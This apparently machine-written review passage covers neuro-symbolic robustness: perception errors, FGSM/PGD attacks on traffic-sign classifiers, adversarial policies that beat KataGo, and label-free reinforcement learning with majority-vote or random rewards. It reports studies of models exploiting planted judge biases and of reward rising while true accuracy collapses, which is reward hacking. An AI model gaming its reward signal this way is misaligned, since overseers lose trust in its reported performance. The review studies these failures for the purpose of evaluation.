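The robot studies do not separate errors in reading a scene from errors in deciding what to do. Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, separated the two. They gave vision-language models pictures of handwritten digits or coloured shapes, with one of three tasks: add two numbers, determine whether a row of binary digits contains an odd number of 1s, or check whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour. The training pictures had three digits per number or three objects, and the hardest test pictures had seven, but the rules stayed the same.

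The learned baseline was a model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on 10,000 pictures with the right answers. In the neuro-symbolic version, called VLC, the same model only lists what is in the picture, and a fixed logic circuit calculates the answer. The researchers tested VLC with the original pretrained model and again after fine-tuning that model on concept labels for every object in the training pictures. The numbers are percentages of right answers:

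| Task | Size | Fine-tuned on answers | VLC, pretrained model | VLC, fine-tuned on concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3 | 79.7 | 54.6 | 86.5 |
| Addition | 7 | 1.4 | 52.1 | 53.1 |
| Odd number of 1s | 3 | 99.8 | 97.4 | 99.8 |
| Odd number of 1s | 7 | 52.0 | 60.3 | 83.8 |
| Shapes and colours | 3 | 100.0 | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| Shapes and colours | 7 | 57.8 | 92.2 | 97.4 |

The fine-tuned baseline was nearly perfect on two of the tasks at the size it had trained on, but its accuracy fell almost to chance with seven objects. VLC's accuracy fell much less.

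For seven-digit addition, the pretrained model read both numbers correctly in 52.1% of pictures, and VLC got 52.1% of the sums right, so essentially all its errors came from perception. Chen and colleagues compared VLC with Prism, which reads the pictures with the same model but uses a language model to apply the rule. Prism got only 30.7% of the sums right. Because perception was the same in both, exact rules account for the difference of about 21 points. With binary digits, Prism was at chance even for rows of three.

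This is the clearest evidence in these studies that exact rules improve robustness. A short Python program did as well as the circuit on the binary digits, so the result doesn't depend on the circuit. The language model, which had 7 billion weights, may have affected the result. Current models can add seven-digit numbers easily, so the gap would probably be much smaller now.

The baseline's failure also depends on the model. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a different vision-language model of about the same size, fine-tuning on answers nearly matched VLC on seven shapes, scoring 97.7% to VLC's 98.0%. On seven-digit addition it still scored far lower, with 13.5% to VLC's 78.7%.

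Some changes in appearance lowered the accuracy of both kinds of system. When Chen and colleagues turned the digits red, the fine-tuned baseline and VLC stayed within about a point of their original scores. When they rotated each digit by ten degrees, accuracy on addition fell by 16 points for the baseline and 12 for VLC. The circuit can't help the network recognise shapes that were absent from training, and on these VLC fell from 100% to 80.6% and the baseline from 100% to 72.9%.

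With the pretrained model, VLC needed only five worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning on the task, and at seven digits or objects it outperformed a baseline trained on 10,000 labels. So a system can be more robust with far fewer task-specific labels. But people wrote the rule, the model learned to read digits in pretraining, and the circuit had no part in training. The rule replaced the reasoning the baseline had to learn, but did not teach the network any concepts. The best version of VLC used a concept label for every object, which is more labels than the baseline needed.

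### Why exact rules do not correct misread inputs

A rule program receives only symbols, so it cannot check them against the original input. If a picture shows 640 and 280 but the network reads 540 and 280, the program returns 820, which is the correct sum of the misread numbers. It could reject the misreading only if the numbers broke its rule, and the addition rule accepts any pair of numbers.

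The effect is easy to calculate for the task with binary digits. Suppose the network misreads each digit with probability p, independently of the others. The answer is right if the number of misread digits is even, because two errors cancel out. For n digits, the probability of this is:

P(right answer) = (1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ) / 2

If the network misreads 5% of digits, even a perfect circuit gives the right answer 86% of the time for three digits, 74% for seven and 55% for 21, which is little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

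Chen and colleagues ran a similar test. They started with the true concepts, flipped each one with a chosen probability, and passed the result to the circuit. Every answer was right when no concepts were flipped, and accuracy fell as the flip probability rose.

Some rules can give the right answer even when some objects are misread. In the task with shapes, two objects that clash are enough to make the answer "no", whatever the others look like. The pretrained model read all seven objects correctly in only 62% of pictures, yet VLC answered 92% of the questions correctly. As with reasoning shortcuts, the answers can be right when the concepts are wrong, so a different rule applied to the same readings could do much worse.

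ViperGPT, another system in the comparison, uses a language model to write a program for each task, and the program then calls an object detector. The programs were correct, but the detector could not pick out the separate digits in the addition pictures. ViperGPT got 20% of three-digit sums right and almost none of the seven-digit ones.

Chen and colleagues also tried a simulated driving task in which 21 concepts determine whether a car may go forward, stop, turn left or turn right. After fine-tuning on concept labels, the model got all 21 right in 37% of ordinary test scenes and 32% of scenes with new combinations of permitted actions. If errors were independent, this would mean about 95% accuracy on each concept, so a rule that uses many concepts would often have at least one wrong. VLC still chose the right actions more often than the other systems.

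### Traffic signs under attack

An attacker doesn't need a new kind of scene, because tiny changes to a familiar picture can be enough. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates how each pixel affects the network's loss and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the loss larger:

attacked picture = picture + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

Here ε limits how far any pixel can change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps within the same limit and usually finds more damaging changes. The standard defence is adversarial training, which applies these attacks to the training pictures and trains the network to classify the altered pictures correctly.

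In *NeuroShield*, Shafiee Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi (2026) added symbolic rules to adversarial training on pictures of German traffic signs. They wrote a table listing attributes of each of the 43 signs, such as shape, colours and type of icon. A stop sign, for example, has to be red and octagonal. The network predicts these attributes alongside the sign, and the loss penalises it for being more confident in a sign than in that sign's attributes. If it gives "stop sign" and "red" a probability of 0.9 each but "octagon" only 0.5, the attribute probabilities multiply to 0.45. This is half the probability of the sign, so with equal weights the penalty is −log 0.5, or about 0.69.

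The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. The numbers are percentages of signs classified correctly:

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7 | 36.7 | 25.5 |
| Rules only | 97.9 | 38.3 | 19.9 |
| FGSM examples | 96.5 | 45.0 | 35.0 |
| FGSM examples and rules | 98.2 | 63.1 | 42.7 |
| PGD examples | 4.5 | 43.6 | 38.7 |
| PGD examples and rules | 98.5 | 65.8 | 56.0 |

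Training with rules alone did not protect the network against attack, and under PGD it did worse than the ordinary network. Combining rules with adversarial training appears to add 17 or 18 points over adversarial training alone in the comparisons that Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues emphasise.

But the baseline in one of those comparisons seems faulty. The network trained on PGD examples classified 4.5% of unaltered signs correctly and 38.7% of attacked ones. An attacker can always leave a picture unchanged, so a proper attack should never raise accuracy. A fault in the training or testing seems more likely than the researchers' suggestion that strong attacks during training distorted how a similar network represented ordinary pictures. That distortion wouldn't explain why attacked pictures were easier to classify. The baseline trained on FGSM examples looks sound, and the rules improve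 on its accuracy by 18 points under FGSM but only 8 under PGD.

The attacks were also fairly weak. FGSM takes a single step, and the paper doesn't state how many steps PGD took. Neither attack was designed to change the attribute predictions along with the sign prediction. An attacker who wants the network to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign could also try to make it predict a round shape. Since both predictions come from the same internal features, one change to the image might alter both.

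A network trained with rules and much larger FGSM changes, with ε at 0.5, scored 74% under FGSM and 25% under PGD. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the test allowed changes of the same size, an attacker could turn every picture the same plain grey. No classifier could then get 74% right, so the score would only mean that FGSM had failed to find the worst change.

The gain in this study most likely comes from better perception. Exact rules can't explain it, because the rules affect only the training loss and nothing enforces them on the finished network. Every network trained on a class label for every picture, and the table of attributes turned each label into several more. The study didn't include a network that learned the attributes as ordinary extra labels, without the logical penalty, so the gain may have nothing to do with logic.

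### Attacks on Go programs

Go programs are a much better test of whether a system trained without human labels can be robust. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play, and its tree search follows the rules of the game exactly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program only to beat KataGo. The attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could run its network on any position, but had no access to its weights.

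The attacker first won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and KataGo was behind at that point under the scoring rules it had trained on. The attacker, trained with 0.13% of the computation used for KataGo, won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo played without search.

Wang and colleagues blocked this attack with a hard-coded rule that forbids KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games. An exact rule can improve robustness in this way if someone knows which mistake to forbid.

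They then trained a new attacker against the defended program. It leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and captures the whole ring. KataGo's network usually gives itself a better than 99% chance of winning for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The new attacker also beat the undefended version, and more search helped only a little:

| Positions searched per move | Games the attacker won |
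|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move, and searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacker loses even to human amateurs.

Search can't reliably repair the mistake, because it uses the network to judge the positions it reaches. The rules determine exactly which moves are legal, but they don't show whether a ring of stones is in danger unless the search continues to its capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website with the game records, includes positions in which KataGo still missed the right move after searching a billion positions. This is the same problem as a misread digit, except that the network misjudges a position instead of misreading an image.

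One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without any help from a computer. Other people have used it to beat several other Go programs.

### Defences in Go

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further, and it then won 47% of games against the network of May 2023 searching 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In each case, they trained a new attacker against the finished defence:

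| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games a new attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network, the vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network dropped to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research group FAR.AI. Another attacker beat the program from the nine rounds in 81% of games when that program searched 512 positions, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. So search gives more protection once the network has had some training on the problem.

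In the nine-round defence, the program played 18% of its games in each round against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time, but the next attacker found a slightly different ring. People see little difference between these rings and find them about equally easy to defend against. The program seems to have learned a list of dangerous shapes without the general idea, much as the language models in the train experiment listed examples instead of finding a rule.

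Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use rings. The attacker gets KataGo to give up two stones for nothing, and KataGo then can't take the attacker's stone back because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. The attack still won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions, which is enough for superhuman play. Giving a network the exact consequences of a rule therefore doesn't guarantee that it will use them well.

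These experiments show that exact rules, training without labels and superhuman average play are not enough for robustness, even together. They don't show that the lack of labels caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions that expose its mistakes. Human games may or may not include such positions, and neither study attacked an otherwise identical program trained on human games.

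Defending against any one known attack took little computation. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against a large enough variety of attacks, which would require ways to find them with much less computation. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while someone attacks it.

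## Learning without labels and without symbolic guidance

The Go experiments tested how robust a system is when it has exact rules. To find out whether a system needs such rules, researchers have to remove them, or replace them with a signal unrelated to the right answer, and measure what the system still learns.

### Self-supervised learning

Language models are the most familiar case. Their pretraining loss includes no rules of grammar, logic or arithmetic, yet they learn to write grammatical sentences and do some arithmetic and programming before any training with rewards from a checker.

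Text already consists of symbols, so images are a harder test. DINOv3, a vision model that Meta released in August 2025, has 7 billion weights and trained on about 1.7 billion images without labels or captions. Two copies of the network receive different crops of the same picture, and training makes the first copy's description more like that of the second, whose weights are a running average of the first's. The copies could match perfectly by giving every picture the same description, the same failure that Stewart and Ermon's networks had with physical rules. The training method therefore has to keep the descriptions of different pictures distinct.

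The finished network doesn't output category names. To test it, Meta's researchers froze its weights and trained a simple classifier on its outputs, using labelled photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. The classifier got about 88% of new ImageNet photographs right. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects at odd angles and in unexpected rooms, it got about 79%, compared with about 66% for the previous version, DINOv2. So a network can learn, without labels or rules, features that remain useful under a fairly large distribution shift. People still had to supply the names, as they did for the digits in the Sudoku experiment, and ObjectNet doesn't test deliberate attacks.

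### A model's own majority vote

In reinforcement learning, a model's own answers can replace the answer key. The training program collects many of the model's answers to one problem, treats the most common one as the label, and rewards every answer that matches it. The program still compares answers, but it has no information about which are right.

In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, only 37% of the majority-vote labels were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose the right answer is 12 and the model's eight answers are 15, 15, 9, 7, 20, 31, 4 and 18. The most common answer, 15, becomes the label. That label is wrong, but the other six answers are also wrong and correctly get a reward of zero.

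The 92% figure makes the method look better than it is. When the majority answer is wrong, the method rewards that answer and makes the model more likely to give it again. The method can only help on problems where the model already gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one.

On small sets of unlabelled problems, training a model on its own majority answers can be enough to improve it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, went from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school competition, after such training. R-Zero, a 2025 system, also has a copy of the model invent the problems. The copy is rewarded most when about half of the solver's answers agree with the majority. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights gained about 6.5 points on mathematics benchmarks this way. But as the problems got harder over three rounds, the share of majority answers that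 were correct fell from 79% to 63%. Absolute Zero avoids this decline because Python calculates the answers, however hard the tasks become.

Longer training tends to end in collapse. Gupta and Joshi report that on large training sets, every reward of this kind in one study eventually led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. Average accuracy can also hide losses. Across three models, training made 21.6% of the problems unsolvable for the model and only 0.7% newly solvable, although accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose. That can happen if a model becomes more consistent on problems it usually solved and stops solving those it solved occasionally.

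A little outside checking prevents much of this. In the system that translates answers into Lean before proving them, one model averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks when trained on majority answers that passed the proof check, compared with 35.56 when trained on true answers. This is good evidence that a symbolic component can replace labels, even if it accepts some wrong answers.

People can also check the answers. In another study, labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. Long training seems to need some outside information about which answers are right, but it doesn't have to come from symbolic components.

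### Rewards at random

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that a model sometimes still learns when a coin toss replaces the checker that identifies right answers. This suggests that a checker doesn't always teach a model by identifying right answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model solved 49.4% of them before training.

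| An answer earns a reward if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| It matches the right answer | 29.1 |
| It matches the model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| It matches a majority answer that is known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It contains an answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A coin toss accepts half of the wrong answers and rejects half of the right ones, so J is 0, and the analysis by Rad and colleagues predicts aimless drift. Models from two other families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, improved clearly when the rewards were right, but random rewards usually left them no better, roughly as predicted, or made them worse. Even the Qwen model gained little from the uninformative rewards on AIME 2025, which contains problems written after the model's training data was collected. Its results ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5.

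#### Clipping and old habits

Shao and colleagues trace the gain to clipping, a safeguard in the training algorithm that limits how far a word's probability can move in each round, typically to within 20% of its old value. A word with probability 0.5 can therefore move to between 0.4 and 0.6. For a word with probability 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Because clipping holds back increases for unlikely words but not for very likely ones, random rewards can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

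Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code, although the model had no way to run it. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to as much as 95.6%. The researchers also tested the model without this training, making it begin each answer with a sentence announcing a solution in Python. This raised accuracy by 15.0 points, so much of the gain was available without any learning. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama and OLMo models by between 1 and 29 points.

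This also helps explain why rewarding a word linked to code ruined two models in experiments by Egashira and colleagues. Shao and colleagues improved Qwen2.5-Math models by rewarding them for mentioning Python. Code accompanied right answers in the Qwen models and wrong answers in the other two. A faulty checker can therefore seem excellent if researchers test it only on a model in which the behavior it rewards already accompanies right answers.

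Code can't be the whole explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that uninformative rewards also helped a Llama model on two types of logic task, and that model almost never wrote code.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the role of clipping. In their runs with the same Qwen model, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of words, and accuracy often rose when they turned it off. They calculate that the ordinary part of each update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. This comparison isn't decisive, because under random rewards the ordinary part should largely cancel out over many updates, while a small bias in one direction can accumulate. The runs without clipping are better evidence, though Shao and colleagues found that accuracy in such runs could rise or fall by chance.

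#### Prior ability

Chen and colleagues think the important factor is how good the model already is. Suppose it writes G answers to a problem and n of them are right. A perfect checker would give the right answers a combined advantage, before dividing by the standard deviation, of:

n × (G − n) / G

With 16 answers, this is 4 if half of them are right and 1.75 if 14 are. Random rewards remove the same amount on average, so a strong model loses less. But this leaves nothing, on average, to favour right answers in any model. The formula explains why strong models train more steadily, but it explains much less well why they improve.

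Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen-Math family. A Llama model previously trained on the answers of a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards, before that run became unstable. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress when trained on harder problems. They conclude that memorised test problems can't explain the gains, but they also report signs that the Llama model's base model and teacher had both seen MATH-500.

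#### Contamination

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested directly whether models had memorised benchmark problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and gave the right final answer to 53.6%, without seeing the full question. Llama 3.1 completed 3.8%. On a newer set of problems, neither model completed any.

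They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, each with five or ten steps, and trained on 700 of each kind. A program calculated the answers, and the reward depended on how close the model's answer was. With correct rewards, the Qwen model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts it made before this training. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding the worst answers quickly ruined the model. In this experiment, the model clearly learned from the program's calculated answers.

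Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorised answers inside the network. They took a Qwen model trained with uninformative rewards and copied its internal activity, one layer at a time, into the original model. Copying the activity of certain middle layers recovered many of the right answers gained in training, but doing the same in Llama had almost no effect. They could also raise or lower the Qwen model's score on contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening particular neurons. Training still produced a small gain on a clean benchmark. This gain came from the same questions whichever reward they used, so it probably reflects better formatting.

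#### Random rewards on new problems

Contamination seems to explain much of the Qwen result, but not every case where random rewards help. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* by Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), they also helped on newly generated problems. The researchers trained two versions of OLMo 2, saved at different stages of pretraining, on identical sets of answers with identical random rewards, so any difference in outcome had to come from the models themselves. The earlier version gained 0.6 points on average from one set of answers and 2.9 from the other. The later version, which had just begun a stage of pretraining on more specialised data, gained 4.5 and 13.7.

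One run raised the later version from 13.5% to 80.0%, but it was the best of 16 runs, and the average gain was 4.5 points. Picking out the best run requires knowing the right answers, so the 80.0% is not a result of training without labels. Wu and colleagues found no stable gain from random rewards, but that is compatible with an occasional lucky run, so the two findings conflict less than they appear to.

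In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random strings. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step, the best of 32 runs raised the model's score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The model can't have learned any mathematics from random strings, so training must have made it better at using what it already knew.

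How much a model gains from correct rewards also depends on what it learned from text in pretraining. Early versions of OLMo 2 barely improved even with a perfect checker. Two versions both started at 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic, but with the same correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%.

Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute over the cause unresolved. Whatever the cause, a Qwen model's gain on an old benchmark is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the checker.

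### Proofs in ordinary language

Mathematics offers a comparison at a much higher level. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof relied on Lean. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The models worked entirely in ordinary language, and people graded their proofs.

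A model can therefore reach this level without a proof checker while it works, but it is less clear whether it can do so without one in training. Google DeepMind described reinforcement learning on data that included theorem proving, and OpenAI described general-purpose reinforcement learning. Neither company said in its announcement whether a formal checker graded any training proofs. Even without a formal checker such as Lean, training might have used programs that compare final answers, which are also symbolic components.

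In 2026, AI systems proved many open results, and many of the proofs came with Lean code. The code is excellent evidence that a proof is right, but it doesn't show how the model learned to find it. Lean might have supplied rewards during training, guided the search for the proof, or only checked the final text. In the last case, it would have had no effect on the need for labels, just as the rule layer that overrides a finished driving network has none. Outsiders can't tell from the proof which of these happened, so unless a laboratory describes its training, its results aren't evidence for or against symbolic guidance in learning.

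### Symbols that nobody built in

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that trained neural networks contain something close to symbols, whereas all these comparisons treat a neural network as the alternative to symbols.

A network represents a sentence as a long list of numbers. If it just added up the numbers for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would look the same. One solution is to combine each word with its role in the sentence before adding. Let "cats" be 2 and "dogs" be 5, and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0, 1) = (2, 5), while "dogs chase cats" becomes (5, 2). The general formula is:

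representation = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the list of numbers for an item, rᵢ is the list for its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. W and b stretch and shift the result, so the pattern may not be visible in the numbers.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether networks use this kind of structure without being designed to:

1. They chose a set of roles for a task, such as "subject" or "second letter in the list x".
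2. They fitted the formula so that its output came as close as possible to the network's own representations.
3. They replaced the network's representations of the input with the formula's and let the network finish the task.

In GPT-OSS, an open language model from OpenAI, the replacement reduced accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. The researchers could also edit the model's internal representation of the input. By subtracting "polite" in one role and adding it in another, they made the model respond as though the economists were polite instead of the tourists. Across 31 kinds of edit, 90% worked. For every task except arithmetic, the formula also worked well on pairs of items and roles that the researchers had left out when fitting it.

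The evidence is limited because the researchers chose the roles themselves, used short and tidy inputs, and analysed only one large model in this much detail. The formula describes how the network stores information but not how it produces that information or calculates with it.

If networks develop symbolic structure by themselves, their success is poor evidence that intelligence can do without symbols. But it also weakens the case for building symbols in, because ordinary training produced this structure in networks that started without it. Sutton would expect general methods to find such structure by themselves. McCoy and colleagues take the middle position that networks come close to being symbol systems but aren't quite. When they trained a second network to reconstruct sentences from one layer of GPT-OSS, it succeeded 71% of the time with the model's own representations and 96% with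 the cleaner versions produced by the formula.

They add that this structure may depend on training data that people produced with symbols, and that language models receive far more text than a child hears. Built-in symbols might still reduce the data needed, as Marcus claimed.

Symbolic structure inside a network doesn't make it robust. McCoy and colleagues cite experiments in which networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. They suggest that a network may develop orderly representations only for combinations in its training data. Written rules don't have this limit, as Marcus argued using the example of a rule for copying digits.

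### Need and usefulness

Learning without labels does not require a symbolic component. DINOv3 learned to represent images without one, and language models learn most of what they know before a checker is involved. The ObjectNet result shows that a system can be reasonably robust to distribution shift without rules, but not whether rules would have helped.

The case for symbolic components is strongest where a model has to improve beyond what it already knows. Majority votes and random rewards mostly bring out existing abilities, and they tend to fail over long runs or on new problems. Training on correct answers calculated by a program produced steady improvement on those new problems, and adding a proof check made majority-vote training almost as effective as training on true answers. Human labels could have supplied the same information in both cases, but a program can supply it for any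 number of problems without further human work, provided that the task has exact answers and the model has already learned enough to produce some of them.

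## What a convincing demonstration would have to show

Suppose engineers use no labels to train the car that must stop if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian. They claim that traffic rules made this possible and also made the car robust. The experiment below would test both claims.

The car trains in a simulator, where it repeatedly drives up to junctions. A checker evaluates each approach, using an existing object detector to list the lights and pedestrians in the camera picture and traffic rules to determine from that list whether the car should have stopped. The car earns a reward if it did what the rules require. The simulator also keeps an exact record of what was at the junction. Training never uses this record, because there is no such record for real roads, but researchers can use it afterwards to find out what the car learned.

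### Cars that cost the same to train

The engineers first record everything people contributed, in hours where possible. If they spent 200 hours writing rules and debugging the checker, they could have labelled 72,000 pictures in that time at ten seconds each, so the fair comparison is with a car trained on 72,000 labels. That car's engineers may choose any method that doesn't use rules, including self-supervised learning on unlabelled pictures, and may start from the same detector. Both teams get the same amount of computation, including any used to run the checker and try out settings.

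Both teams use a simulator that people built and a detector trained on pictures that other people annotated. Sharing these keeps the comparison fair, but "without labels" then means only "without new labels".

Five cars are enough to separate the main effects:

| Car | Training signal | Rule layer in the finished car | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-trained | The checker's verdicts | No | The claim itself |
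| Coin-toss | Random verdicts, with the same share accepted | No | Shows what the car learns without the rules |
| Label-trained | 72,000 human labels | No | Shows whether rules can replace labels |
| Rule-trained with layer | The checker's verdicts | Yes | Shows what exact rules add in use |
| Label-trained with layer | 72,000 human labels | Yes | Shows whether that gain needs training without labels |

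The coin-toss car is the ablation. Some language models improved a great deal when trained on random rewards, and without this car nobody could rule out the same effect here. If the rule layer helps the last two cars equally, that gain is not evidence about whether the system needs human labels.

The engineers should repeat the comparison with, say, 20 and 2,000 hours of human work, and with larger networks. If Sutton is right, the advantage of the rules will shrink as the networks grow.

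Researchers also have to define "robust enough" before they start. A reasonable definition is that the rule-trained car fails no more often than the label-trained one, within a stated margin, under every condition on the test list.

### Concepts

A car can stop in all the right places and still confuse pedestrians with red lights. To detect this, people annotate pictures that none of the cars trained on, marking each as showing a red light, a pedestrian, both or neither. A thousand pictures of each combination would be more useful than 4,000 from ordinary driving, most of which would probably show neither. Researchers learn which confusions to look for by counting the possible shortcuts beforehand.

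These annotations are labels, but they don't undermine the claim as long as they are used only for testing. Using them indirectly to build the system also counts as training. For example, if the engineers pick the best of ten networks by its score on these pictures, human labels have helped to produce the car. The engineers would need a separate annotated set to choose a network, and would have to report that set as human input.

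A demonstration should present its results as a full table of true combinations against reported ones, because a shorter summary can hide a shortcut. Marconato and colleagues describe one such summary, concept collapse, which is 1 − p/m, where m is the number of true combinations and p is the number the network ever reports. A network that reports "red light only" whenever the car has to stop uses two of the four combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. A network that swaps pedestrians and red lights uses all four, so its collapse is 0, although it is wrong about every scene that contains a pedestrian or a red light but not both.

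Where nobody can annotate the pictures, an ensemble such as BEARS can reveal some shortcuts, but not one that all its networks have learned.

### The checker

Before training, the engineers compare the checker's verdicts with the simulator's record. An overall error rate isn't enough, because it doesn't show which cases the checker gets wrong. Suppose the detector misses 2% of pedestrians. If it misses them at random, the car will mostly learn more slowly. But if it misses the ones hidden by a lorry in front, the car can learn to follow lorries closely, and the checker will then accept driving over a crossing while people are on it.

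During training, a program logs the true outcome of every approach alongside the reward, as in the study of access-control decisions with an exact score. The engineers shouldn't see this log until the run is over. If they stopped a run because the true score had dipped, they would be using the log as supervision. So they have to fix the length of the run in advance. The run also has to be long, because a model may take many steps to exploit a flaw in its reward. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, models took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six of the eight biases that researchers had planted in a judge, and never exploited the other two.

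Gupta and Joshi also propose a protocol for reporting such experiments. They wrote it for language models, but most of it carries over:

| What the protocol asks for | What the engineers would report |
|---|---|
| The checker's identity, version and settings | The detector's version and confidence threshold, and the text of every rule |
| Both error rates on the model's own outputs, at the start and end of training | How often the checker accepts a dangerous approach and rejects a safe one, for the untrained and the finished car |
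| Deliberate attempts to fool a model-based checker | Verdicts on scenes built to confuse the detector |
| The true reward beside the training reward | The simulator's log |
| More than one model family, and a random-reward baseline | Two network designs, and the coin-toss car |
| Test material newer than the model, and a check for contamination | Junctions filmed after the detector's training data was collected |
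| Results by category | Separate figures for red lights, pedestrians, both and neither |
| Variation between runs, with final and best checkpoints | Every run, including the failures |
| Released verdicts and code | The checker and its verdict on every approach |

The protocol requires error rates at the start and end of training because a checker that is accurate when the car drives badly may be much less accurate when it drives well. It doesn't require an account of human work or a baseline with equal effort, which are relevant only to the claim about labels.

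### Test conditions

Someone outside the team should draw up the list of test conditions and publish it before training starts. Otherwise, if the car failed under one condition, the engineers could add that condition to the training data and call the next test a success. The conditions should vary what the car sees, the rules it has to follow, and what it is trying to do.

A test could change the inputs by adding snow, an unfamiliar design of traffic light, and combinations missing from training, such as a pedestrian crossing against a green light. It could change the rule by making the car an ambulance, as in the earlier example, and change the goal by making it a taxi that has to pull up beside a waiting passenger. A taxi that had swapped its concepts of pedestrian and traffic light would pull up beside a traffic light instead.

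The test also has to record how much work it takes to adapt each car. A car with a rule layer needs one new line of logic, while the others may need retraining.

*LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of everyday interactions between people and robots, includes a more drastic change. One part gives models explicit social norms, which the researchers reversed to test whether models follow the stated norms or rely on prior knowledge. Of 57 cases that models passed under the original norms, they also passed 56 under the reversed ones. An equivalent test for the car would use a closed track where red means go.

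Each condition also needs repeats and close variants. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this kind of consistency in language models, using 544 prompts in families of four. Each family is based on one question that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and variants. The same models succeeded on every family when given several chances, so they failed because they were inconsistent.

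Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the 86% doesn't estimate everyday reliability. Their design is still worth copying. For the car, a family could be four versions of one crossing, with the pedestrian in a dark coat, pushing a bicycle, half hidden by a van, or coming from the other side. The car drives each version several times and passes only if it is right every time. Changing details that shouldn't matter helps reveal when a system has memorised cases, as renaming the trains did in the logic problems. A car needs consistency more than a chatbot does because a trip has many crossings. If it handles each crossing correctly 97% of the time, independently of the others, it gets through 20 crossings without a mistake on only 54% of trips.

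### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose the finished car makes 3,000 approaches on a closed track, with dummies as pedestrians, and never fails. If p is its true failure rate and the trials are independent, the probability of n clean trials is:

P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

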